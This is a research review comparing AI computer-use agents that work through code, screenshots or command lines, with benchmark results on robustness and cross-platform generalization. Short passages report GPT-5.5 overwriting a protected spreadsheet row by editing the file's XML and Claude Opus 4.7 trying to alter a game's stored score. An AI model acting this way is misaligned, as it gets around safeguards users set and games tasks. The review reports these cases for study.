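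The baseline GUI agent can also use code, because an agent that receives only screenshots can still open a terminal window and type commands into it. Across the agents that *OSWorld 2.0* analyses, terminal commands made up 24.7% of actions and mouse clicks 27.4%. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files. StateAct's lead therefore can't be explained simply by code replacing clicks. StateAct runs code directly, whereas the baseline has to read the terminal from a screenshot.

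The shell-only version earned less partial credit than the baseline, which shows that code isn't enough. But it also lacked the subagents and the final check, so the loss of the screen accounts for only part of the drop.

Of the versions with one part removed, the one that returned mouse and keyboard control to the main agent did worst. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that acting on program state is the largest source of the gain. But the change also fills the main agent's context with screenshots that a subagent would otherwise have kept out of it, and the test can't separate the two effects.

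Replacing StateAct's GUI subagent with SFR-CUA, a weaker 31-billion-parameter model from Salesforce, lowered partial credit by 18.4 points. That is a very large effect for a part that StateAct used in 28 tasks. If the whole loss fell on those tasks, each would have lost 71 points on average. Perhaps the main agent called the weaker model more often, or results vary widely from run to run. On four other benchmarks, the same replacement changed the score by less than three points.

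On the much shorter tasks of OSWorld-Verified, StateAct completed 78.4% and the baseline 77.3%. Yang and colleagues conclude that working on program state mainly helps with long tasks. But the final check and the checklist should also matter more on long tasks, so this comparison doesn't show which part of StateAct is responsible. StateAct also raised Opus 4.8's partial credit on two sets of fairly short phone tasks, from 69.0% to 81.9% on AndroidWorld and from 51.3% to 70.1% on MobileWorld, so task length isn't the only factor.

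The final check passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. Only 14 of those had a fault of the kind it can reliably find, such as a missing file or one saved in the wrong place. Most of the others contained a wrong value, and a checker that reads the same documents in the same way as the agent tends to arrive at the same wrong value. An agent with direct access to a file can read its contents exactly but may still not know what they should be.

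### Coding agents on tasks made for the screen

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are the most widely used systems that work through code. In May 2026, *Towards Universal Digital Agents* tested both inside the virtual computers of OSWorld-Verified, giving each agent the text of the task and no special method for operating the screen.

| Model | Coding agent, original grading | Coding agent, after audit | Screenshot-driven |
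|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% (Codex) | 71.8% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.9% (Claude Code) | 68.5% | 78.0% |

Even under the original grading, the coding agents completed about half of a benchmark designed for GUI agents. The audit raised their scores by changing a net total of about 65 of each agent's 355 runs from failure to success.

OSWorld's scripts check only the end state, so they don't penalize an agent for taking an unexpected route, as the research group Epoch AI notes. But whoever writes a script has to anticipate what a correct end state looks like, and an agent working through code can produce correct end states that the script doesn't cover. Suppose a script saves the open spreadsheet window before it reads the file. If the agent has edited the file on disk while the window still holds the old version, the script may overwrite the correct work and then mark the task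 as failed.

A separate study, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), examined failures on five benchmarks. On OSWorld, 14.0% of the failures it audited were valid solutions that the scoring scripts had rejected, and one task was impossible on the released virtual machine. The May audit overturned 39% of Codex's failures and 37% of Claude Code's. Either the scripts are much more likely to reject valid solutions when they are done in code, or the May audit was more lenient.

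The table has no audited scores for the screenshot-driven agents. If 14% of their recorded failures were also valid solutions, they would score about 81% or 82%, and their lead over the audited coding agents would grow from 7 and 9.5 points to about 10 and 13. The original grading greatly understated the coding agents' scores, but they still finished behind after the audit. Screenshot-driven agents have improved since. On 1 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% using only screenshots, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), and the best system of any design had reached 90.2%.

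Coding agents also have trouble with exact formatting. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave Codex and Claude Code a standard exam in Microsoft Office, with an hour per task and unrestricted tools. Codex scored 68.8% and Claude Code 53.0%, against a human reference score of 95.5%. Nearly all their code ran without errors, but they lost marks on exact style names, colour values, chart layouts and animation settings. A program can read and set most of these values in the file, so the agents probably had more trouble knowing which value the task required than setting it.

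### When programs expose too little

The main reply from the other two views is that many programs offer no usable data or commands. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. For each task, every agent had the same starting state, goal and final check. The GUI agents could use only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The command-line agents could make changes only through commands for each application, and their instructions forbade them to edit the files directly.

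The best GUI agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, Codex with the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%. The gap was far wider with the same model, as GPT-5.4 completed 24.3% through the command line.

Missing commands were the main cause. The existing ones could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual points in the final checks. When asked to add four chapter labels to a recording in Audacity, an audio editor, the GUI agents did it through the menus, but the command-line agents all failed because their commands did not reliably write labels into the project. The command-line agents did better at building a four-page diagram in draw.io. They created pages and shapes directly, while the GUI agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram unfinished.

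Zhou and colleagues then had Codex add the missing commands and repair the faulty ones, and its success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. The higher figure is an upper limit, because Codex made the repairs knowing what the final checks required, which it would not know for a user's own task. Even with the repairs, Codex completed 35.3% of web tasks and 41.7% of spreadsheet tasks, compared with 88.2% and 61.1% for the GUI agent. The spreadsheet result seems to contradict StateAct's best example, but StateAct could open and edit a workbook directly, which this test did not allow.

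*OpenComputer* (2026) lifted that restriction by letting Claude Sonnet 4.6 combine application commands with a shell and Python scripts. On 343 tasks that suit both methods, the model completed 67.2% this way and 73.0% through the screen. It was more than four times faster with commands, at 141 seconds per task instead of 622. Some users would accept a slightly lower success rate for that speed.

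Many phone tasks can be done through commands. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) provides command-line solutions for 103 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and 101 of MobileWorld's 117. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 71.8% and 51.9% on the two benchmarks, while the best of three open GUI agents scored 69.3% and 43.2%. The open agents run on different and probably weaker models, so the comparison is weak evidence about which interface is better. Since most tasks have a command-line solution, a lack of commands was not the main limit on Claude Code's scores, at least on a test phone whose command line is open to it. Ordinary phones are more restrictive, because Android keeps one app from reading another's private files.

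One answer is to build the missing commands. *CLI-Anything* (2026), the project that supplied the commands in both desktop tests, points out that applications already contain file formats, rendering engines and programming interfaces that developers could open to agents, with the screen as a fallback. This is most practical for programs that run on the user's computer. A bank or an airline keeps its data on its own servers, and only the company can decide to offer commands for it.

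Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents already avoid the graphical interface too much. The company has a commercial interest in this argument because it is developing a vision-first agent. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 booked a hotel suite by finding the website's internal programming interface and sending the reservation directly to it. When asked to play a game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to change the stored score. Steelman Labs says that agents bypassed the graphical interface in most tasks, but *OSWorld 2.0* reports a figure of about 33% for the two models.

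Agents that work through code can also bypass rules that the interface enforces. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying XML and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. A spreadsheet program would normally block that change, but it can't block a script that edits the file directly. Opus 4.7 worked more through the application and kept the workbook intact, but it missed an approval that had arrived in another system.

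Steelman Labs also argues that clicking a button should take less work than working out a website's hidden programming interface. That is plausible when the agent has to discover the interface for itself, as in the hotel booking. But where suitable commands already exist, code was faster in *OpenComputer*'s timings.

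## Does the skill survive a change in how the interface looks?

An agent that works only from screenshots is exposed to changes in an interface's appearance. If it learned to find Thunderbird's gear icon on a white toolbar, it also has to find it on a black one, at another zoom level, or after an update that swaps two buttons. By contrast, code that edits a file works the same way whatever theme the application uses, and an accessibility tree stays the same when a designer changes only the colours.

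Researchers test this with matched pairs, running the same model on two versions of an interface that differ in one visual property but have the same task and correct control. Because the task is the same, a consistent difference in results comes from the visual change. An ordinary grounding test has one design per screen, so a model that has memorised where search boxes usually sit can score as well as one that recognises them.

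### One page in four versions

Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, applied this design to single clicks. They started from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites that includes saved copies of the pages. The copies contain the pages' code, so a browser can redraw them with changes. The researchers took 390 steps and made four versions of each:

- The original page, redrawn without changes.
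- A restyled page, with a randomly chosen visual theme and the buttons in a different order.
- The page at 70% zoom, a common browser setting.
- The page with text at 80% of its size, but no smaller than 11 pixels.

The restyled version changes both colours and positions, so their effects can't be separated. After each change, a program found the target's rectangle again. People then checked every step and kept it only if the rectangle was right and the instruction matched only one control in all four versions.

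Each page also has two instructions. The direct one names the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button". The relational one describes the target by its position relative to the nearest other control, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". This makes 3,120 test items in total.

All three models have seven billion parameters. ByteDance trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and GTA1-7B is UI-TARS-1.5-7B after further reinforcement learning with the click reward. Each model answered every item twice, once after writing out its reasoning and once directly. The table shows the share of clicks that hit the target, averaged over both conditions.

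| Model | Direct, original page | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, original page | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 83.6 | 45.0 | 40.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 | 84.9 | 35.0 | 29.6 |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8 | 89.2 | 65.8 | 57.8 |

Zooming out lowered scores by 3 to 8 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised positions at a fixed scale, and they saw models click where the target would have been at full size. But zooming out also halves the area of every target, and the ScreenSpot-Pro scores showed that small targets are harder to hit. Enlarging the pages to 130% would help tell the two explanations apart, because it would move the targets while making them easier to see.

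### Net change and flip rate

Average accuracy can hide a lot of change in individual answers. Let $n$ be the number of matched pairs, $b$ the number that went from right to wrong after the change, and $c$ the number that went from wrong to right. Then

$$\text{net drop} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

With three models, two kinds of instruction and two reasoning modes, each visual change has 12 × 390 = 4,680 pairs.

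| Change to the page | Right to wrong ($b$) | Wrong to right ($c$) | Same result | Flip rate | Net drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 3,954 | 15.5% | 5.2 points |
| Restyled | 378 | 320 | 3,982 | 14.9% | 1.2 points |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 4,180 | 10.7% | 0.7 points |

Restyling changed whether a click hit its target nearly as often as zooming out did, but about as many clicks improved as got worse, so average accuracy barely changed. Judged by averages alone, the models would look robust to restyling. However, about 12% of the clicks that hit the target on the original pages missed it after the restyling, which matters to someone who relies on an agent to press a particular button.

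Restyling probably did not cause all of these flips, since a model can give different answers to the same screenshot. Wang and colleagues evaluated UI-TARS-1.5 twice, and its accuracy on the original pages was 63.0% in one evaluation and 63.3% in the other. They do not report a flip rate for repeated runs on an unchanged page, which is the baseline for judging the 14.9% flip rate.

To judge whether a net drop was more than chance, they used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs that did not flip:

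$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The effect of zooming out was significant in 9 of 12 comparisons, restyling in one and smaller text in none. However, each comparison has only 390 pairs. If 58 of them flip, about 15%, $b$ has to exceed $c$ by 16 to reach significance, which is a drop of 4.1 points. Restyling could easily lower a model's score by two or three points without the test detecting it.

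### Instructions that describe a position

The kind of instruction affected accuracy far more than the look of the page did. On the original pages, switching from direct to relational instructions lowered accuracy by 27.1 points for GTA1, 41.9 for Qwen2.5-VL and 56.0 for UI-TARS-1.5.

A change in how the interface looks is a particular problem for systems that pair a planner with a grounding model, because the planner may describe a control partly by what is next to it.

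UI-TARS-1.5 did better than its base model when the instruction named the target, but ten points worse when the instruction described the target's position. One error reported in the paper suggests a reason. A model told to click the "First Name" text box clicked the printed label instead of the box beneath it. A habit of clicking the words quoted in the instruction usually works when they name the target, but leads to the wrong control when they name a neighbour, as they do in instructions that describe position. UI-TARS's training data contained millions of controls paired with descriptions, which could strengthen this habit, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

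They suggest more broadly that supervised training on interface data makes models better at matching names to controls but can weaken their spatial reasoning, and that reinforcement learning with a click reward teaches spatial reasoning better. The scores of 45.0%, 35.0% and 65.8% fit this account, but three models are too few to establish it.

ByteDance has not published the training recipe for UI-TARS-1.5, so the researchers rely on the recipe for the original UI-TARS. GTA1 differs from UI-TARS-1.5 in its training data as well as its training method. Wang and colleagues list UI-Vision among GTA1's training sources, which includes instructions that describe a control by its position. Training on such instructions may be why GTA1 improved. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on the same data, one with the next-token loss and one with the click reward.

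Written reasoning narrowed the gap for UI-TARS-1.5 from 63.3 points to 48.7. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the screenshot contains enough information but the model fails to extract it in one pass. Reasoning tended to hurt performance on direct instructions, and it made GTA1 worse in every condition. GTA1 learned to output only coordinates, and that format, rather than reinforcement learning, may be why reasoning made it worse.

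### Whole tasks in a different design

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on whole tasks instead of single clicks, in six small applications including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. A settings file controls the applications' colours, fonts and content. The agents attempted the same 15 short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list, in each design. These are the success rates of three of the agents, in per cent.

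| Agent | Input | Default | Dark theme | Black and white | Script font |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Screenshot and accessibility tree | 78 | 81 | 82 | 84 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Screenshot and accessibility tree | 75 | 69 | 77 | 76 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Screenshot | 41 | 5 | 42 | 43 |

UI-TARS-1.5 completed almost no tasks with the dark theme. It opened an irrelevant application in half of its runs, compared with 5% in the default design. A handwriting-style font did not hurt its performance, although a person would find it harder to read than a dark theme.

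Ullrich and colleagues suggest that the dark theme's lower contrast may be the cause, but another of their experiments makes it doubtful that contrast is the full explanation. At 1920 by 1080 pixels, UI-TARS-1.5 completed 69% of tasks in the default design and 6% in the dark one. At 1280 by 720, it completed 63% and 61%. The colours were the same at both sizes, so the failure depended on the combination of theme and resolution.

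GPT-4o and Claude may be steadier than UI-TARS-1.5 because they use the accessibility tree, where a dark theme doesn't change the names, or because they are much stronger models. In a smaller test of 12 tasks, GPT-4o completed all of them with the tree and 11% with screenshots alone, and both results were the same in the dark and default designs. Its score without the tree was too low for the dark theme to lower it much.

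In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs each, from the early web to the present, and kept the tasks and data fixed. Depending on the design, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 20.4% to 27.8% of the tasks when it read the pages' HTML, and 2.6% to 21.4% when it used screenshots with numbered marks. People completed about 97% of the tasks in every design.

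Google's Gemma-3-12B does not show the same contrast. The gap between its best and worst designs was 7.4 points with marked screenshots and 7.2 points with HTML. The designs also differ in more than appearance. Some old pages put the search box at the bottom, and the modern shop has pop-up advertisements, so an agent may need to take different steps as well as recognize buttons that look different.

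### Training with randomised appearance

If models overfit to the designs they have seen, training on many designs might help. Robotics researchers use a similar method, called domain randomisation, in which they vary textures, lighting and colours in simulation so that a robot learns to ignore them.

Wang and colleagues tried it on UI-TARS-1.5 with up to 25,000 training steps in randomised versions. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's matrices and learns a small correction to some of them:

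$$W' = W + BA$$

$W$ is an original matrix. $B$ has only eight columns and $A$ eight rows, so the correction has few adjustable numbers, here 0.042% of the model's parameters.

The training did not work. Average accuracy on the original pages was 63.3% before training and 61.4% to 63.1% after it, depending on the data. Zooming out still lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 6.0 points, about the same as before. Adding data made the results worse. On direct instructions at 70% zoom, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 77.2% after the longest training on 25,000 examples. An equally large mix of ordinary grounding data from five public collections didn't help either, so the problem is probably more the training method than the randomised pages. Wang and colleagues claim only that this standard recipe fails. Reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning all the parameters, might work on the same pages.

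Ishmam and Marino had better results with whole tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model that reads the accessibility tree, on successful runs by a stronger agent. These runs included the agent's reasoning, plans and notes as well as its actions.

| Training data | Success on the oldest design | Success on the modern design | Success on a sixth design, never used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
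| None | 22.0% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Oldest design only | 23.0% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Modern design only | 13.6% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Five designs | 31.7% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

After training on one design, the model did worse on the others, often worse than with no training. Training on five designs improved its performance on the sixth, but part of that gain may come from having about five times as many examples. Because the model reads text, the experiment can't show that training on varied designs would make a screenshot-only agent more robust.

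### Noise in live tasks with newer models

GUI-Perturbed covers only web pages and three related models of seven billion parameters, so its results may not apply to large commercial models. The closest test of them is *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which ran seven agents on 172 web tasks and 35 Android tasks, with and without 42 kinds of everyday interference, such as pop-ups, slow loading, incoming calls and misleading labels. Six agents used GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Anthropic's computer-use agent, used Claude Opus 4.8.

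Each agent had three attempts of at most ten steps, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Every agent did worse with interference. On the web, Self-Operating Computer, an open-source agent, had the highest scores and fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. WebVoyager had the largest relative drop, from 31.3% to 17.9%. On Android, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent each solved 14 of the 35 tasks without interference. With interference, Mobile-Agent-E solved nine and AppAgent three.

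Counting the best of three attempts makes agents look more dependable than they are. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, Self-Operating Computer's scores would imply a success rate of about 48% per attempt without interference and 34% with it. That is a relative loss of 28%, compared with 17% when calculated directly from the published scores.

Visual changes were the least harmful kind of interference. They reduced the number of solved tasks by 16.0%, compared with 23.1% for controls that behaved unexpectedly, 26.7% for misleading content and 35.3% for timing problems. The visual changes included overlays that can cover a control, as well as changes in font size and screen orientation. Some changes to appearance alone, such as a blurred grey page, had almost no effect.

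Visual changes did alter what the agents did along the way. Wu and colleagues measured this with the action difference rate:

$$\text{ADR} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of steps in the clean run, and $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the substitutions, deletions and insertions that turn it into the noisy run. Visual changes had the highest average of the four categories, 1.15. Even for tasks an agent solved both with and without interference, the average over all categories was 0.81. Two clean runs would also differ somewhat, so interference can't account for all of that figure. Still, extra steps take time and give an agent more chances to do harm. The share of runs in which Anthropic's agent avoided unsafe actions fell from 98.6% to 78.6% under interference.

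Agents that click coordinates, including Anthropic's, lost relatively little performance when the interface's appearance changed, while some that choose from a list of elements lost more. This is evidence against the argument for adding the interface's structure. Wu and colleagues call the result exploratory because the seven agents differ in many other ways. Another limitation is that GPT-5.5 did the scoring, though it agreed with human judges on task success in 94% of a sample.

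A smaller experiment points in the same direction for appearance alone. *Affora* (2026), which presents a design system for interfaces that agents can use easily, tested agents on the same tasks under extreme themes and layouts while keeping the underlying structure intact. Every run succeeded. The paper limits this finding to the components, tasks and kinds of input it tested. Because no run failed, the experiment also doesn't show whether a change of theme would matter more on harder tasks.

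### When the look affects what the agent chooses

A page's design can influence an agent's decisions even when the agent can find every control. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the look or position of one item on saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR, keeping the item's text the same. There were 48 variants. Four agents browsed each page 50 times per variant and clicked the item they preferred.

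Giving an item a bright background raised its share of clicks by 11.7 percentage points on average across seven colours. OpenAI's computer-use agent chose an item 36.4% of the time when it was unaltered, 49.6% when it had an orange background, and 5.5% when it was in a sidebar. Enlarging the item by half raised Qwen3-VL-8B's selection rate from 32% to 68%. Moving a hotel from the top of Booking's list to the middle lowered UI-TARS-7B's selection rate from 18% to zero.

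Typefaces and text colours usually made little difference. Blurring the whole item, including its text, reduced clicks sharply, while blurring only its picture usually did not. For Qwen3-VL-8B, however, a very slight blur of the picture cut its click rate from 32% to 6%.

These figures measure preference rather than skill, because no item on the page was the correct answer. People also favour large, colourful items near the top of a page. But someone who asks an agent to pick a hotel probably wants it to compare prices and reviews. A hotel's owner could also win bookings from such agents by changing a background colour.

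## Does the skill carry over to unfamiliar applications and operating systems?

A new theme or a larger font changes how an application looks, but not its menus or procedures. An unfamiliar application differs in all of these, and an unfamiliar operating system can also have different controls and gestures. The screenshot-only view is based on the premise that one learned policy can serve every interface. If so, an agent should cope with unfamiliar software without further training.

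### Four levels of novelty

Suppose an agent has practised creating notes in Markor, a note-taking app for Android. Its next job can be new to different degrees:

- a new instance of the same task, with another file name and another text
- a new task in Markor, such as deleting a note
- a task in an application it has never practised in, such as a chat program
- a task on another operating system, such as creating a note on an iPhone

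To measure one of these levels, researchers decide what has to be new and call it the context $c$. It can be the instance, the task or the application. They divide the contexts into two sets with no overlap, train the agent only on the first and measure

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \in C_{\text{test}}}\left[\,r \mid c\,\right], \qquad C_{\text{train}} \cap C_{\text{test}} = \varnothing$$

where $r$ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average success rate over contexts that training never included.

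In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar websites, using 2,350 recorded tasks. They set aside every task from two broad subject areas, information and services. From the other areas they set aside some whole websites, and then a fifth of the tasks on the remaining websites. That left 1,009 tasks for training.

Their agent chose among ranked page elements much as SeeAct does, but it worked from the HTML alone. They fine-tuned Flan-T5, a Google language model, on the training tasks to make the choice. The table gives the share of individual steps with both the right element and the right operation. GPT-4 received three worked examples but no fine-tuning.

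| What is new | Test tasks | Flan-T5, fine-tuned | GPT-4 (50 tasks per row) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 252 | 52.0% | 36.2% |
| The website | 177 | 38.9% | 30.1% |
| The website and its subject | 912 | 39.6% | 26.4% |

The fine-tuned Flan-T5 model scored about 13 points lower on unfamiliar websites than on familiar ones, but moving to unfamiliar subject areas made no further difference. Deng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mainly from how sites are designed and operated, since tasks in different fields share many operations. Models in 2023 rarely completed whole tasks. Flan-T5 finished 5.2% on familiar websites, 5.1% on unfamiliar websites and 2.9% in unfamiliar subject areas.

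GPT-4's scores suggest that unfamiliarity accounts for only part of the drop. Nobody had fine-tuned GPT-4 on any of these websites, so the training split gave it no advantage on the first row, yet it still lost 6 and 10 points. Some of the held-out websites were probably harder, though 50 tasks per row give only a rough estimate.

Many task descriptions in the new-task set, the easiest of the three test sets, closely resemble those of training tasks. *AdaptAgent* (2024) found this using Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two descriptions share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Book a flight from Paris to Rome" and "Book a flight from Oslo to Lima" share five of nine words, a similarity of 0.56. The 52.0% may therefore partly reflect performance on known tasks with new details.

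### Practice in some apps, tests in others

*Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds cleaner training and test sets from the phone benchmark AndroidWorld. AndroidWorld generates tasks by filling in the blanks in 116 templates, such as "Create a new note named {file name} with the following text: {text}", so researchers can produce as many instances as they need. Gu and colleagues balanced the difficulty of the two sets and checked by hand that no instance appeared in both.

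The agent started as the seven-billion-parameter UI-TARS and was trained with GRPO. It tried each task eight times, with at most 20 steps per attempt, and earned a reward only if AndroidWorld's script confirmed the end result. Every step of an attempt received the same credit. The last column gives the gain in success rate on the test instances after 500 rounds of training.

| What is new | Training instances | Test instances | Test templates | Test apps | Gain (points) |
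|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instance | 1,149 | 234 | 78, all practised | 17, all practised | 21.8 |
| The task template | 836 | 54 | 18, all new | 14, all practised | 15.7 |
| The app | 905 | 48 | 16, all new | 5, all new | 8.3 |

Gu and colleagues also report a gain of 26.1 points on new instances, but that comes from a longer run with a different test set. In the comparable runs, the agent gained less than half as much on new apps as on the apps it trained on. Its success rate on the new apps levelled off early but kept rising on the training apps, so a lot of what it learned after that was specific to those apps. A different reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, gave the same gains for new templates and new apps.

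On new apps, the gain was four tasks out of 48, from nine to 13. The apps were not part of this round of practice, but UI-TARS had already trained on many recorded phone tasks, some of which may have come from the same apps.

Some skills transferred to tasks the agent had never practised. After training, it could delete a given recipe from a list, which it had failed to do before. Gu and colleagues attribute this to practice on a task that involved searching for a food by name, which also requires picking out the right item.

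Transfer between operating systems has been studied less. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter agent that practised on live iOS apps. Reinforcement learning changed only its planner, while the model that locates controls stayed frozen. The agent matched Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on real iOS apps. On Android, where it had not practised, its success rate was nearly seven times that of the version trained only on demonstrations. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the demonstration-trained version must have completed less than about 15% of the Android tasks, so the ratio reflects a weak baseline as well as successful transfer.

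### One agent on six platforms

OS-Omni allows the broadest comparison of operating systems. The benchmark has 48 tasks each for Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, plus 12 that combine a desktop with an Android phone. Shen and colleagues tested nine models with screenshots alone. At each step, a model received the current screenshot and the three most recent steps with their screenshots. It had up to 300 steps on a single-platform task. A program then inspected the saved files, databases and application records.

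Thirty graduate students wrote the tasks over two months. They compared the number of steps a person would need on each platform and revised tasks that differed too much. Other people, who had basic software skills but had never seen the tasks, did the tasks to provide the human scores. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by people and by five of the models. The last column gives the number of tasks that use applications built for the benchmark.

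| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GLM-5.3 | Qwen 3.8 Max | Tasks with custom apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6 | 89.6 | 85.4 | 95.8 | 68.8 | 6.3 | 2 of 48 |
| Web | 76.9 | 87.5 | 70.8 | 81.3 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 48 of 48 |
| Android | 72.6 | 77.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 8.3 | 31.3 | 43 of 48 |
| Windows | 78.4 | 66.7 | 62.5 | 58.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 33 of 48 |
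| macOS | 79.8 | 50.0 | 54.2 | 39.6 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 27 of 48 |
| iOS | 75.2 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 18.8 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 27 of 48 |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3 | 58.3 | 83.3 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 0 of 12 |

People scored between 72.6% and 83.3% on every platform. Gemini 4 Argon had the widest range of the leading models, from 95.8% on Linux to 18.8% on iOS. The best model on each platform beat people by 21 points on Linux, 11 on the web and 9 on Android, but trailed them by 12 on Windows, 26 on macOS and 34 on iOS.

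With 48 tasks per platform, one task changes a score by about two points. The differences on the web, Android and Windows are between four and six tasks each, so chance could explain them, particularly because the comparison uses the best of nine models. The differences on Linux, macOS and iOS are about 10, 12 and 16 tasks, which are too large to be explained by chance.

In the tasks that combine a desktop with a phone, Opus 5.5 matched people and the other two leading models fell well behind. There are only 12 of these tasks, each worth 8.3 points, so the ranking is uncertain. In *JarvisGUI*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested open-source agents on 150 composed tasks, two thirds of them across devices. The agents did much worse on tasks that spanned devices than on single-device tasks.

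### Why the same model does well on Linux and badly on iOS

The human scores show that the iOS and macOS tasks aren't harder for everyone, but they could still be harder for agents in particular. Several causes are possible, and the table can help us assess some of them.

Training data may explain why models do better on some platforms than others. Developers can create practice environments far more cheaply for Linux, which runs free of charge on any server, than for macOS and iOS, which require Apple hardware. OSWorld, which developers have used since 2024, runs on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and shares programs such as LibreOffice, Thunderbird and GIMP with OS-Omni's Linux tasks. The order of the platforms also differs between models. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, completed 33 Linux tasks and four Android tasks, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max completed three Linux tasks and 15 Android tasks.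 If the platforms differed only in difficulty, the order should be roughly the same for every model. Training data is the obvious explanation for the difference, but the developers have not published enough about it to check.

Training on screens from a platform can help a model click accurately on that platform. In *GUI-AC*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a grounding model on phone screens, then desktop screens, then web pages. After training on phone screens alone, it hit 86.6% of the desktop text targets in ScreenSpot, and after desktop screens it hit 92.2%. Its accuracy on desktop icons barely improved, from 70.0% to 70.7%. SeeClick, an older model that learns by imitation, went through the same sequence, and its score on desktop text rose from 52.1% to 79.8%. Without desktop training data, a model can therefore score about 6 or 28 points lower on desktop text, depending on how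 it learns.

Setting a date on an iPhone often requires turning a picker wheel, while a desktop program offers a text field. Software keyboards can cover the field that the agent needs, and permission prompts interrupt it. Shen and colleagues list such failures but do not count them by platform. Touch input in general can't be the main cause of failures on the iPhone, because Android also uses it, and Opus 5.5 completed 81.3% of the Android tasks.

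**Drivers and instructions.** On desktops and Android the model can send several actions at once, but on iOS it must return exactly one per step. Running out of steps is unlikely to explain the iOS scores, since people needed about 68 steps per task on average and the agents had 300. A fault in the software that turns the model's output into a swipe could also lower the scores. Shen and colleagues showed that every task is solvable by running a reference solution for each, but this doesn't show that a wheel responds to the agent's drag as it would to a finger.

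The instructions also differ. The Windows instructions forbid the agent to open a terminal, while the Linux ones don't, though they tell it to work through the visible interface. This might help explain why scores are higher on Linux than on Windows. It can't explain the gap between Linux and macOS, because their instructions are almost identically worded.

**Custom applications.** Of the 300 tasks, 180 use programs that the team wrote, including a shop, a bank and a ride-hailing service. These programs can't have been in any model's training data, whereas 46 of the 48 Linux tasks use ordinary software. Familiar programs may well have helped on Linux, but custom programs can't explain the weaker results on iOS and macOS. Those two platforms have 27 custom-program tasks each, fewer than the web (48) and Android (43), where the best models did much better.

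People needed an average of 89 steps for a macOS task and 46 for an Android one, despite efforts to make the tasks comparable. Part of the macOS deficit may therefore come from longer tasks.

OS-Omni therefore gives good grounds to reject general difficulty, touch input and custom applications as the main reason for the low iOS and macOS scores. It can't separate the effect of training data from that of controls and drivers, because each operating system comes with its own version of all three. Nine of the custom applications exist in several versions with identical data, so researchers could run a sharper experiment by setting the same task in the same banking application on a Mac, a phone and a web page. Differences in the result would then come from the platform, not the task. The team's diagnostic test with numbered marks would also be worth running on iOS.

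### Learning an application after meeting it

Since practice in other applications helps only a little, several groups let the agent learn the new application itself. Gu and colleagues gave their agent eight practice tasks in each of the five unseen apps and 50 more rounds of training. Training a separate copy of the model for each app added 10.4 points, and training one copy on all five added 6.3. But the practice tasks used the same templates as the test, so the test then measured success on new instances of tasks the agent had just practised rather than success in an unfamiliar app.

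Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CoAdapt-GUI*, adapt two things at once, a set of written notes and a small correction to the model's parameters. Each note has the form

$$w = \langle c, P, F, V \rangle$$

where $c$ states when the note applies, $P$ describes a procedure, $F$ lists known failures and ways to recover, and $V$ states how to check that the task is complete. A program rejects any note meant for use in other apps if it contains an app's name, a button label or screen coordinates, since these would mislead the agent elsewhere.

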